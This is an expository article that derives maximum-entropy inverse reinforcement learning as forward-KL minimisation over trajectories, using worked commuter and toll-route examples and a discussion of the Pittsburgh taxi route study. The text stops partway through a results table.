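# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as KL minimisation over trajectories, and when the reduction holds

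## Trajectories, rewards, entropy and KL divergence

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each step of behaviour, and searches for behaviour that scores well. In the inverse problem, the reward function is unknown and has to be inferred from behaviour, usually demonstrations by an "expert". This suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, which they can do competently, though they doubt they could write down how a good driver trades speed against following distance, lane choice and pedestrian safety.

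Behavioural cloning uses demonstrations more directly, fitting the expert's actions by supervised learning without learning a reward. A reward is more useful when circumstances change. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues describe a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at one junction and fail at a junction the expert never visited. A learned reward may instead capture a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, which applies on any road.

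Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the maximum-entropy form of the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They model the expert's behaviour as a probability distribution over trajectories and choose the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely.

### States, actions and trajectories

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The next state then follows with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. These probabilities are the dynamics, and they depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; when episodes have a fixed length, it may also vary with the time step. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A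 Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write its probability as a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of initial states and $T$ the number of steps. Only the factors $\pi$ belong to the agent. Take a commuter who drives over a bridge on nine mornings in ten and through a tunnel on the tenth, and suppose that the bridge jams on one morning in five. The trajectory "bridge, then jam" has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The 0.9 carries information about what the commuter wants, and the 0.2 is a fact about traffic.

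The total reward of a trajectory is the sum of its step rewards, $R(\tau)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$. Many authors discount later rewards by a factor below one, but over a finite horizon the factor can equal one. Much of the early work assumes that the reward is linear in known features, $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The features $\phi$ might record the type of road or the sharpness of a turn, and the learner must find the weights $w$. The total reward is then $w\cdot f(\tau)$, where $f(\tau)$ is the sum of the features along the trajectory. As Abbeel and Ng point out, a policy's expected reward under this assumption depends only on its feature expectations, $\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\tau)]$.

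### Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

If the expert acts optimally, the true weights must satisfy $w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\ge w\cdot\mu(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. But $w=0$ also satisfies all these inequalities, because every policy is optimal when nothing earns any reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the general problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

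Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer note that other differences matter only in states that the demonstrations never reach. For example, if the commuter's options also include a ferry, someone who always takes the bridge could have scores of 3 for the bridge, 2 for the tunnel and 1 for the ferry, or scores of 3, 1 and 2. If the bridge closes, the tunnel is the best option under the first set of scores and the ferry is the best under the second. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, call the set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations the feasible set, and argue that using a reward in a new setting requires a further criterion for choosing among the policies that the set allows.

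Researchers have tried several such criteria. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Bayesian methods keep the whole set of rewards and assign each a probability, though as of 2022 Gleave and Toyer knew of no demonstration beyond fairly simple environments. Abbeel and Ng did not try to recover the reward and looked only for a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. If the two feature expectation vectors are within $\epsilon$ of each other, the policies' expected rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$ under every linear reward whose weight vector has length at most one. The true reward is one of these, so the learner performs about as well as the expert without knowing which it is.

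But matching averages is also ambiguous, because different policies can produce the same average. Suppose the only feature is travel time, and the bridge takes 20 minutes, the tunnel 30 and the ferry 40. A commuter who always takes the tunnel averages 30 minutes, and so does one who tosses a coin each morning between the bridge and the ferry. Ziebart and colleagues objected that earlier work offered no principled way to choose between such policies.

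They also worried about experts who are not perfectly optimal. In the original commuter example, if the bridge has a higher reward than the tunnel, an optimal commuter never takes the tunnel. A nine-to-one split is optimal only if the two routes have equal reward, and then every other split is optimal too, so optimality alone cannot explain the ratio. Explaining it requires a model in which a difference in reward produces a difference in probability. The maximum-entropy model does this by making a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with its total reward.

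### Entropy

The entropy of a distribution measures how uncertain its outcome is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau).$$

With natural logarithms, the commuter's nine-to-one choice of route has entropy 0.325. An even choice has entropy log 2, or 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes, and a choice that never varies has entropy zero.

The principle of maximum entropy is to choose, among the distributions that fit the known facts, the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes the least beyond those facts. In the example with three routes, always taking the tunnel has entropy zero, and tossing a coin between bridge and ferry has entropy 0.693. Taking each route a third of the time also averages 30 minutes, and its entropy, log 3 or 1.099, is the highest of any distribution with that average. Gleave and Toyer mention a game-theoretic argument for the rule. If an adversary can pick the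 true distribution from all those consistent with the data, forecasting the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected logarithmic loss. In a random environment, the entropy of a whole trajectory also includes the randomness of the traffic, so later work uses causal entropy instead, which sums only the entropy of the agent's action choices.

### KL divergence in two directions

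The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters. Let $p_E$ be the expert distribution, the probability with which the expert produces each trajectory, and $q$ the model that the learner adjusts. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,q)$, averages over the expert's trajectories, while reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_E)$, averages over the model's.

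For the commuter, $p_E$ gives the bridge probability 0.9 and the tunnel 0.1. Jams don't affect the KL divergence if the model assumes the same traffic, because the traffic probabilities cancel inside the logarithm. A model that gives each route 0.5 has a forward KL of 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 and a reverse KL of 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. Other models compare as follows.

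| Model's probability of taking the bridge | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 0.9999 | 0.596 | 0.105 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.105 |

Suppose the learner can choose only between the even model and the one that always takes the bridge. Forward KL is lower for the even model (0.368, against infinity for the bridge model), while reverse KL is lower for the bridge model (0.105, against 0.511 for the even model).

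The difference comes from the weights in the two averages. In the forward direction, the tunnel's weight is always 0.1, the expert's probability of taking it, and the logarithm beside that weight grows without limit as the model's probability for the tunnel falls to zero. The model therefore has to give some probability to every route the expert takes. In the reverse direction, the tunnel's weight is the model's own probability of taking it, so the tunnel's term is zero if the model never takes it. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, shows that when the target consists of separate components and the model must reproduce exactly one of them, the reverse KL is $-\log\pi$, where $\pi$ is that component's share of the target. Here the reverse KL is 0.105 for the bridge and 2.303 for the tunnel, so minimising it favours the bridge, which has the larger share.

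The gradients follow the same pattern. If the model turns route scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising, the gradient of forward KL with respect to the scores is $q-p_E$, as *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) sets out. Each entry of the reverse KL gradient includes that route's probability under $q$ as a factor. For the model that takes the bridge with probability 0.9999, the tunnel's entry is −0.0999 for forward KL and about −0.0007 for reverse KL. Gradient descent raises the tunnel's probability in both cases, but much more slowly with reverse KL.

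The same paper adds the qualification that the two directions favour different solutions when the model family is not expressive enough. If the learner may choose 0.9, both divergences are zero there, so the direction does not affect the answer. In inverse reinforcement learning, the family comes from the reward class, the set of reward functions that the learner may choose from. The problem is well-specified if some reward in the class induces exactly the expert distribution, and the direction of the KL matters most when none does.

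Spreading probability also has a drawback. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, call the forward KL fit a moment projection and the reverse KL fit an information projection. They observe that when the target has two peaks, the moment projection averages over them, while the information projection fits one. If an expert steers left of an obstacle half the time and right of it the other half, a single bell curve over steering angles fitted by forward KL is centred on the obstacle, whereas one fitted by reverse KL would be centred to one side.

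By Pinsker's inequality, a trajectory's probabilities under the model and the target differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This holds for either direction of KL, because the gap between two probabilities doesn't depend on their order. *TMPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for diffusion models, therefore seems to overstate the case when it presents the bound as a guarantee of diversity that reverse KL cannot offer. The advantage of forward KL is with rare behaviour. The commuter takes the tunnel with probability 0.1, so a model that never takes it is off by only 0.1 on that route, but its forward KL is infinite, while its reverse KL is not.

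### Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL

Maximum likelihood chooses the model $q_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, that gives the expert's trajectories the highest average log-probability. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of forward KL shows what this achieves:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,q_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[\log p_E(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[\log q_\theta(\tau)]=-H(p_E)-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[\log q_\theta(\tau)],$$

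$$\text{so}\quad \arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[\log q_\theta(\tau)]=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,q_\theta).$$

The expert's entropy $H(p_E)$ does not depend on $\theta$, so it changes the value of the objective but not the optimal $\theta$. The even model of the commuter has an average log-probability of −0.693, the sum of −0.325 from the entropy and −0.368 from the divergence. The argument does not depend on rewards or decisions, and *Stable Global Weighting of Flow Mixtures using Simplex Exponential Moving Average* (2026) applies it to normalising flows, a kind of generative model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same divergence to explain why language models assign some probability to everything in their training text.

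In practice the learner has a finite sample of demonstrations, so maximum likelihood minimises the divergence from the sample, not from the expert. This empirical objective can differ considerably from the population objective, which uses the true $p_E$. If we watch the commuter for ten mornings, the probability of seeing no tunnel trip is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An unrestricted model fitted to such a sample assigns probability 1 to the bridge, so its forward KL from the commuter's real habits is infinite even though its divergence from the sample is zero.

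In inverse reinforcement learning, the model $q_\theta$ has to come from a reward. The central question is therefore when fitting a reward is equivalent to matching a distribution over trajectories, and what follows from the equivalence. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) defines maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as minimising the KL divergence from the expert's trajectories to those that a reward induces. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of the equivalence, showing that, given the true expert distribution, a min-max formulation of reward fitting ranks rewards exactly as trajectory-level KL does. Two difficulties can arise. Making the probabilities sum to one requires a normalising constant that changes with the reward and may be hard to compute, and when the dynamics are random, the resulting distribution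 may be one that no agent could produce by acting under those dynamics. Where the equivalence holds, zero divergence means that the model matches the expert's average for every function of the trajectory, not only the chosen features, and so earns the same expected reward under any reward function, linear or not. If no reward in the class reaches zero divergence, the smallest divergence measures how far the best of them falls short. The divergence cannot identify the expert's own reward, because two rewards that induce the same distribution always have the same divergence.

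## How feature matching became KL minimisation (2008)

Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's feature expectations by searching over policies. Each round of their algorithm finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes an optimal policy for those weights. The search stops when the margin falls below a chosen tolerance. Any single policy found this way might not match the expert, so the learner mixes them. It draws one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout, with the probabilities chosen so that the mixture's feature expectations closely match the expert's.

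Many mixtures of policies match the expert's features equally well, so Ziebart and colleagues chose a distribution over whole trajectories instead of searching over policies. Among the distributions that match those features, they took the one with the highest entropy, following the principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957.

Suppose a driver has three routes to work. Route A has no toll, while routes B and C cross the same toll bridge and then separate. The only feature is the number of tolls, so the three routes have feature values 0, 1 and 1. The expert takes A on half of all mornings and B on the other half, so the expert pays an average of 0.5 tolls per morning. Any distribution that gives A a probability of 0.5 matches this average, however it divides the other half between B and C. For example, a learner that chose A and C with equal probability would match it exactly,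 even though the expert never takes C.

### The exponential form

When the dynamics are deterministic, each action has only one possible outcome, and an agent can produce any distribution over trajectories by randomising its actions. Write $\bar f_E=\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[f(\tau)]$ for the expert's feature expectations. The maximum-entropy problem is

$$\max_p\; H(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau)=\bar f_E,\qquad \sum_\tau p(\tau)=1.$$

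Lagrange's method moves each constraint into the objective and attaches a price, called a multiplier, to violating it. With one multiplier in $\theta$ for each feature, and $\lambda$ for the total probability, the Lagrangian is

$$\Lambda(p,\theta,\lambda)=-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)+\theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau)-\bar f_E\Big)+\lambda\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)-1\Big).$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ is zero:

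$$-\log p(\tau)-1+\theta\cdot f(\tau)+\lambda=0.$$

So $p(\tau)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))$, and $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_\tau e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}.$$

Entropy is strictly concave, so this stationary point is a maximum. The normalising constant $Z$ is the partition function, and its logarithm is the log-partition.

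The original problem did not include a reward, but the term $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$ in the solution has the same form as the linear reward $w\cdot f(\tau)$, with the multipliers as weights. Let $R_\theta(\tau)=\theta\cdot f(\tau)$. Two trajectories with equal reward then have equal probability, and a trajectory with log 2 more reward than another is twice as probable.

In the example, A has probability $1/Z$, B and C each have probability $e^\theta/Z$, and $Z=1+2e^\theta$. The probability of paying the toll is $2e^\theta/(1+2e^\theta)$, which must equal 0.5. This gives $e^\theta=1/2$, so $\theta=-\log 2\approx-0.693$ and $Z=2$. The fitted model assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

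Two of the three routes charge a toll, so a model with $\theta=0$, which gives each route equal probability, predicts that the driver will pay a toll on two mornings in three. The driver pays on only half of mornings, so the fitted weight is negative, which represents a dislike of tolls.

Gammelli and colleagues still teach this derivation in their 2026 textbook. They maximise the entropy of a distribution over trajectories, and the method returns a single set of weights. However, they introduce the method as finding a distribution over reward functions, which better describes Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

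### From maximum entropy to maximum likelihood

The derivation fixes the form of the answer but leaves the value of $\theta$ open. To find it, substitute $p_\theta$ back into the Lagrangian. The entropy of $p_\theta$ is $\log Z(\theta)-\theta\cdot\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[f(\tau)]$, so the model's own feature expectations cancel and what remains is the dual function

$$g(\theta)=\max_p\Lambda=\log Z(\theta)-\theta\cdot\bar f_E.$$

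For any distribution that satisfies the constraints, the bracketed terms in the Lagrangian are zero, so the Lagrangian equals the distribution's entropy. That entropy therefore cannot exceed $g(\theta)$ for any $\theta$. The dual problem is to minimise this upper bound over $\theta$. If some $p_\theta$ matches the expert's features, its entropy equals $g(\theta)$, so $p_\theta$ solves the original problem and $\theta$ solves the dual.

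Now take the forward KL from the expert to the same exponential model. Since $\log p_\theta(\tau)=R_\theta(\tau)-\log Z(\theta)$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_\theta)=-H(p_E)-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[R_\theta(\tau)]+\log Z(\theta)=g(\theta)-H(p_E).$$

The dual function and the forward KL differ only by a constant, so minimising either one maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations.

The log-partition term, $\log Z$, prevents the learner from improving the fit without limit by raising $\theta$. The expert pays 0.5 tolls on average, so a larger $\theta$ always increases the expert's reward. But it also raises the reward of route C, and $\log Z$ includes the reward of every route, even those the expert avoids.

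The result is older than inverse reinforcement learning. In *Inducing Features of Random Fields* (1995), Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty proved it for general exponential models, though they already called it well known, and applied it to the spelling of English words. Their model gives the feature "this character is a lower-case letter" a weight of 1.944, so a lower-case letter in a given position makes a string about $e^{1.944}\approx 7$ times as likely. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the equivalence directly for inverse reinforcement learning. It defines the method as minimising forward KL, then rewrites the objective as the expert's expected reward minus $\log Z$.

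There is also a min-max version. The log-partition is the largest value of expected reward plus entropy that any distribution can reach:

$$\log Z(\theta)=\max_p\big\{\mathbb{E}_p[R_\theta(\tau)]+H(p)\big\}.$$

Fitting a reward therefore means finding the $\theta$ under which the best entropy-seeking agent gains the least over the expert. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with deterministic dynamics, this min-max problem and maximum likelihood agree on a finite sample of demonstrations as well as for the true expert distribution.

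Gleave and Toyer prove the corresponding result for policies. With deterministic transitions and a fixed start state, $\log Z$ is the soft value of the start state, which is the highest sum of expected reward and action entropy that any policy can obtain from it. In the example, the fitted model has an expected reward of −0.693 × 0.5 = −0.347 and an entropy of 1.040, which sum to log 2, or 0.693.

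### The gradient, and why the problem is convex

Differentiating the log-partition gives

$$\nabla_\theta\log Z(\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_\tau f(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}=\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[f(\tau)],$$

$$\text{so}\quad\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[f(\tau)]-\bar f_E.$$

The gradient of the likelihood has the opposite sign, so it is expert features minus model features. Gradient ascent raises a feature's weight when the expert has more of that feature than the model, lowers it when the expert has less, and stops when the two match. Feature matching, which was a constraint in the original problem, is therefore also the condition for the best fit.

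| $\theta$ | $Z$ | Model's probabilities of A, B, C | Model's average tolls | Forward KL from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.44 | 0.155, 0.422, 0.422 | 0.845 | 0.669 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.405 |
| −0.693 | 2 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| −2 | 1.27 | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | 0.213 | 0.546 |

Differentiating again gives the covariance matrix of the features under the model. With a single feature this is its variance, as Della Pietra and colleagues calculate. A covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, so the forward KL is convex in $\theta$ and every local minimum is global. In the example, Newton's method converges quickly. Each step subtracts the gradient divided by the curvature. At $\theta=0$ the gradient of the KL is 1/6 and the variance is 2/9, so the first step goes to −0.75. The second step reaches −0.6931, correct to four decimal places.

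When the features match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal performance holds only for rewards that are linear in those features. Suppose the driver avoids C because its rough surface adds −4 to the reward each time, and no feature records the roughness. The fitted model takes C on a quarter of mornings, so its average reward is 1 lower per morning than the expert's. Abbeel and Ng showed that such losses are at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features leave out.

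With real demonstrations, $\bar f_E$ is an average over a sample. Ziebart and colleagues note that if the features are bounded, standard concentration bounds limit the error in these averages and grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. They also cite Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire, who showed in 2006 that if the learner requires each feature to match only to within some tolerance, the dual becomes maximum likelihood with a penalty on the absolute size of each weight. A feature whose average is poorly estimated gets a larger tolerance and so a stronger penalty.

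### Two KL divergences that are easy to confuse

KL divergence also appears in the original maximum-entropy problem. If there are $N$ trajectories and $u$ gives each the probability $1/N$, then $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)=\log N-H(p)$, so maximising entropy is the same as minimising this divergence. More generally, the learner can replace $u$ with any base measure $q_0$, which weights trajectories before the reward has any effect. The solution is then proportional to $q_0(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}$. Optimising over $p$ is the primal problem, and optimising over $\theta$ is its dual.

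| | Primal problem | Dual problem |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to minimise | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_0)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_\theta)$ |
| What the learner varies | $p$, among all distributions that match the expert's features | $\theta$, the weights of the exponential model |
| What stays fixed | the base measure | the expert distribution |
| Minimum in the three-route example | 0.059 | 0.347 |

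The two minimisations select the same distribution but have different minimum values. In the example, the primal minimum of 0.059 means the fitted model is close to uniform, while the dual minimum of 0.347 measures how far the model remains from the driver's distribution.

The primal problem puts the learner's distribution first inside the KL, as reverse KL does, but Osa and colleagues warn against confusing the maximum-entropy principle with the reverse KL fit, $\min_\theta\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_E)$. In the primal problem the second distribution is only a prior, and the data enter through the feature averages. In a reverse KL fit the second distribution is the expert's, and the fitted model does not, in general, match the expert's features. In the example, the model gives route C some probability at every finite $\theta$ and the expert gives it none, so the reverse KL is infinite. It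 becomes finite, at log 2, only in the limit where the model always takes A and so pays no tolls.

Ziebart and colleagues derived the 2008 model rigorously only for deterministic dynamics, and reached the version for random dynamics by an approximation. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) avoids that approximation by taking the base measure to be the probability of a trajectory's transitions alone, with no factor for the agent's choices. The Lagrangian argument then yields the path model, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to its probability under the dynamics times $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$.

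They also connect the model to relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Abdeslam Boularias, Jens Kober and Jan Peters published in 2011. Its base measure multiplies the transition probabilities by a baseline policy's action probabilities. If all trajectories have the same length and every state offers the same number of actions, a baseline policy that chooses actions uniformly reduces the method to the 2008 model.

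On a road network, where junctions differ, the choice of base measure can change the fitted reward. A driver who picks at random at each junction takes the free road or the bridge with equal probability, and after the bridge chooses evenly between B and C. The three routes then have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. These already give the expert's average of 0.5 tolls, so the fitted weight is zero. The fitted behaviour is the same as before, but the driver now appears indifferent to tolls, whereas under the uniform base measure the driver appears to dislike them.

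### The Pythagorean identity and the residual divergence

Let $p^*$ be the fitted model. For any distribution $p$ that matches the expert's features, and any member $q$ of the exponential family, Della Pietra and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q).$$

They call this the Pythagorean property, because KL behaves here like squared distance in a right-angled triangle with its right angle at $p^*$. To see why it holds, write $p^*$ and $q$ with weights $\theta^*$ and $\theta$. Then

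$$\log\frac{p^*(\tau)}{q(\tau)}=(\theta^*-\theta)\cdot f(\tau)-\log Z(\theta^*)+\log Z(\theta).$$

The right-hand side depends on the trajectory only through its features. Since $p$ and $p^*$ have the same feature expectations, the right-hand side has the same average under both. This average is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$ under $p$ and $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)$ under $p^*$.

If $p$ is the driver's distribution and $q$ is the uniform model with $\theta=0$, the left-hand side is log 3 − log 2 = 0.405. The right-hand side is the divergence from the driver's distribution to the fitted model, 0.347, plus the divergence from the fitted model to the uniform one, 0.059. The two sides agree up to rounding.

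The solutions to both optimisation problems follow from the identity. With $p$ fixed at the expert, the right-hand side is smallest when $q=p^*$, which solves the dual problem. With $q$ fixed at the base measure, it is smallest when $p=p^*$, which solves the primal. The identity also splits the learner's error into $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)$, which training reduces to zero, and the residual divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p^*)$, which no choice of weights can reduce.

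When the base measure is uniform, the residual divergence has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p^*)=H(p^*)-H(p_E).$$

The driver's residual divergence is 1.040 − 0.693 = 0.347 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. It measures how much more predictable the driver is than the features imply. A second driver who takes A on half of mornings and B and C on a quarter each has a residual divergence of zero. Both drivers have the same average toll and therefore the same fitted weight, so the feature averages cannot be used to distinguish them.

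The fitted distribution $p^*$ is always unique, but its weights may not be. If the learner adds a feature that counts free routes, the toll count and the new feature sum to one on every route, so adding the same number to both weights does not change $p^*$. Snoswell and colleagues write that the KL formulation leads to unique reward parameters, but that holds only if no weighted combination of the features is constant across all trajectories.

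### When no finite weight is best

The obvious way to remove the residual divergence is to add a feature that marks route C. Let $\eta$ be its weight. The expert never takes C, so matching this feature requires the model to give C a probability of exactly zero, and an exponential is never zero. For each $\eta$, the best toll weight is $\theta=-\log(1+e^\eta)$, and the forward KL is then

$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^\eta).$$

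At $\eta=0$ this is 0.347, as before. At $\eta=-5$ it is 0.0034, and at $\eta=-10$ about 0.00002. It keeps falling toward zero as $\eta\to-\infty$. With the extra feature, the model can get arbitrarily close to the driver's distribution, but no finite reward induces it exactly.

Della Pietra and colleagues handle this case by adding to the exponential family all the distributions that its members approach in the limit. They point out that their theorem would be false without these additions, because the family might contain no distribution that matches the features. The best fit here in the enlarged family is the driver's own distribution.

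This is common in inverse reinforcement learning, because any feature that records something the expert never does has the same effect. The size of the fitted weight then depends on when the optimiser stops, and is a poor measure of how much the expert dislikes that thing. A penalty on the weights gives the fitted weight a definite value. If the learner adds $0.01|\eta|$ to the objective, the best value of $\eta$ is −3.89 and the model takes C with probability 0.01. This agrees with Dudík and Schapire's result, since a penalty of 0.01 corresponds to a tolerance of 0.01 in the feature average.

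Adding more features in this way eventually causes overfitting. Della Pietra and colleagues show that a model with one feature for each training example, and one more for everything else, can bring its divergence from the sample arbitrarily close to zero. But it only memorises the sample and does not generalise to trajectories outside it.

### When the partition function is finite

With a finite horizon and finitely many states and actions, $Z$ is a finite sum, so it always exists. But trajectories can be arbitrarily long when, for example, a trip ends only once the driver reaches the destination, with no reward after that. Ziebart and colleagues observe that $Z$ can then be infinite even if every step has a negative reward.

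Suppose that before parking, the driver can go round either of two loops as many times as they like, at a reward of −0.5 per loop. There are $2^n$ ways to drive $n$ loops, each with weight $e^{-0.5n}$, so their total weight is $(2e^{-0.5})^n=1.213^n$. The sum over $n$ diverges because the number of trajectories grows faster than their weights shrink. With a reward of −1 per loop, the terms are $0.736^n$ and the sum is 3.78. The reward per loop has to be below −log 2 for the model to exist. Ziebart and colleagues add that if all the demonstrations end after finitely many steps, the reward weights that solve the maximum-entropy problem must give a finite $Z$.

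"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also says that $Z$ always converges for infinite-horizon problems with discounted rewards, which seems to need a qualification. If step rewards are bounded, discounting keeps the total reward of every trajectory above some fixed level. Every term of $Z$ is then larger than the same positive number, so the sum over infinitely many trajectories is infinite. The statement does hold if $Z$ is an average under a probability distribution over trajectories, such as the one produced by a uniformly random policy.

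### Nonlinear rewards

Nothing in the formula for forward KL requires the reward to be linear. If a neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes $R_\theta(\tau)$, the objective is still a constant minus the expert's expected reward plus $\log Z(\theta)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)].$$

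*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds rewards from distances, uses this general form, with the derivatives of the reward in place of the features. For a linear reward $\theta\cdot f(\tau)$, the derivatives with respect to $\theta$ are the features $f(\tau)$ themselves.

For other rewards, the derivatives change with $\theta$. The learner no longer matches a fixed list of features, so the maximum-entropy derivation does not apply. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge this and say that the method still appears to work well in practice. It can still be interpreted as maximum likelihood, and therefore as minimising the forward KL.

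Convexity is also no longer guaranteed. The matrix of second derivatives gains a new term, the difference between the model's and the expert's average of $\nabla^2_\theta R_\theta$, which can be negative. Suppose the learner writes the reward of a toll as $-\theta^2$, perhaps to guarantee that it is never positive. The best fit has $\theta^2=\log 2$, so 0.833 and −0.833 are equally good solutions. Between them, at $\theta=0$, the gradient is also zero because the derivative of $-\theta^2$ is zero there. An optimiser that starts at this point stays there, even though the model predicts an average of 0.667 tolls per morning and the driver pays 0.5. With a linear reward, a zero gradient would guarantee that the features match.

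### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how drivers choose routes. They recorded GPS positions from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. After fitting the positions to a road map, they divided them into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips (about 1,850) and tested on the other 7,403.

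The road network formed a deterministic decision process with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 turns as actions. Each route's 22 features counted the miles driven on each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the turns of each kind. Each trip ended at its destination, and the same weights applied to all destinations.

A network of this size has too many routes to list, so the learner needs another way to compute $Z$. The paper's algorithm works backwards from the end of the trip and stores at each junction the total weight of all ways to continue. In the three-route example, the junction after the bridge has two continuations with a weight of 1 each, so it stores 2. At the start, the free road contributes 1 and the bridge contributes $2e^\theta$, which gives $Z=1+2e^\theta$. Dividing each contribution by the total gives the probability of each turn. A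 forward pass then multiplies these probabilities along the roads to find the expected number of visits to each segment, which gives the model's feature expectations.

For the taxi data, the researchers reduced the computation further by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good routes. They compared the result with three alternatives. The first predicted the fastest route from road speeds. The second was maximum margin planning, which fits weights so that the demonstrated routes score better than all others by a margin and assigns no probabilities to routes. The third was an action-based model, in which the probability of each turn grows exponentially with the value of the best route that follows it. They tested both this model's most likely route and the lowest-cost route under its learned weights.

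The action-based model looks similar to the maximum-entropy one, but it compares turns only by the best route that follows each one and ignores how many routes follow. If A, B and C are equally good, the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. The action-based model splits its probability evenly between the free road and the bridge, so A gets one half and B and C get a quarter each. Sequence-model researchers call this label bias, and it can mean that the best behaviour is not the most probable one.

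| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
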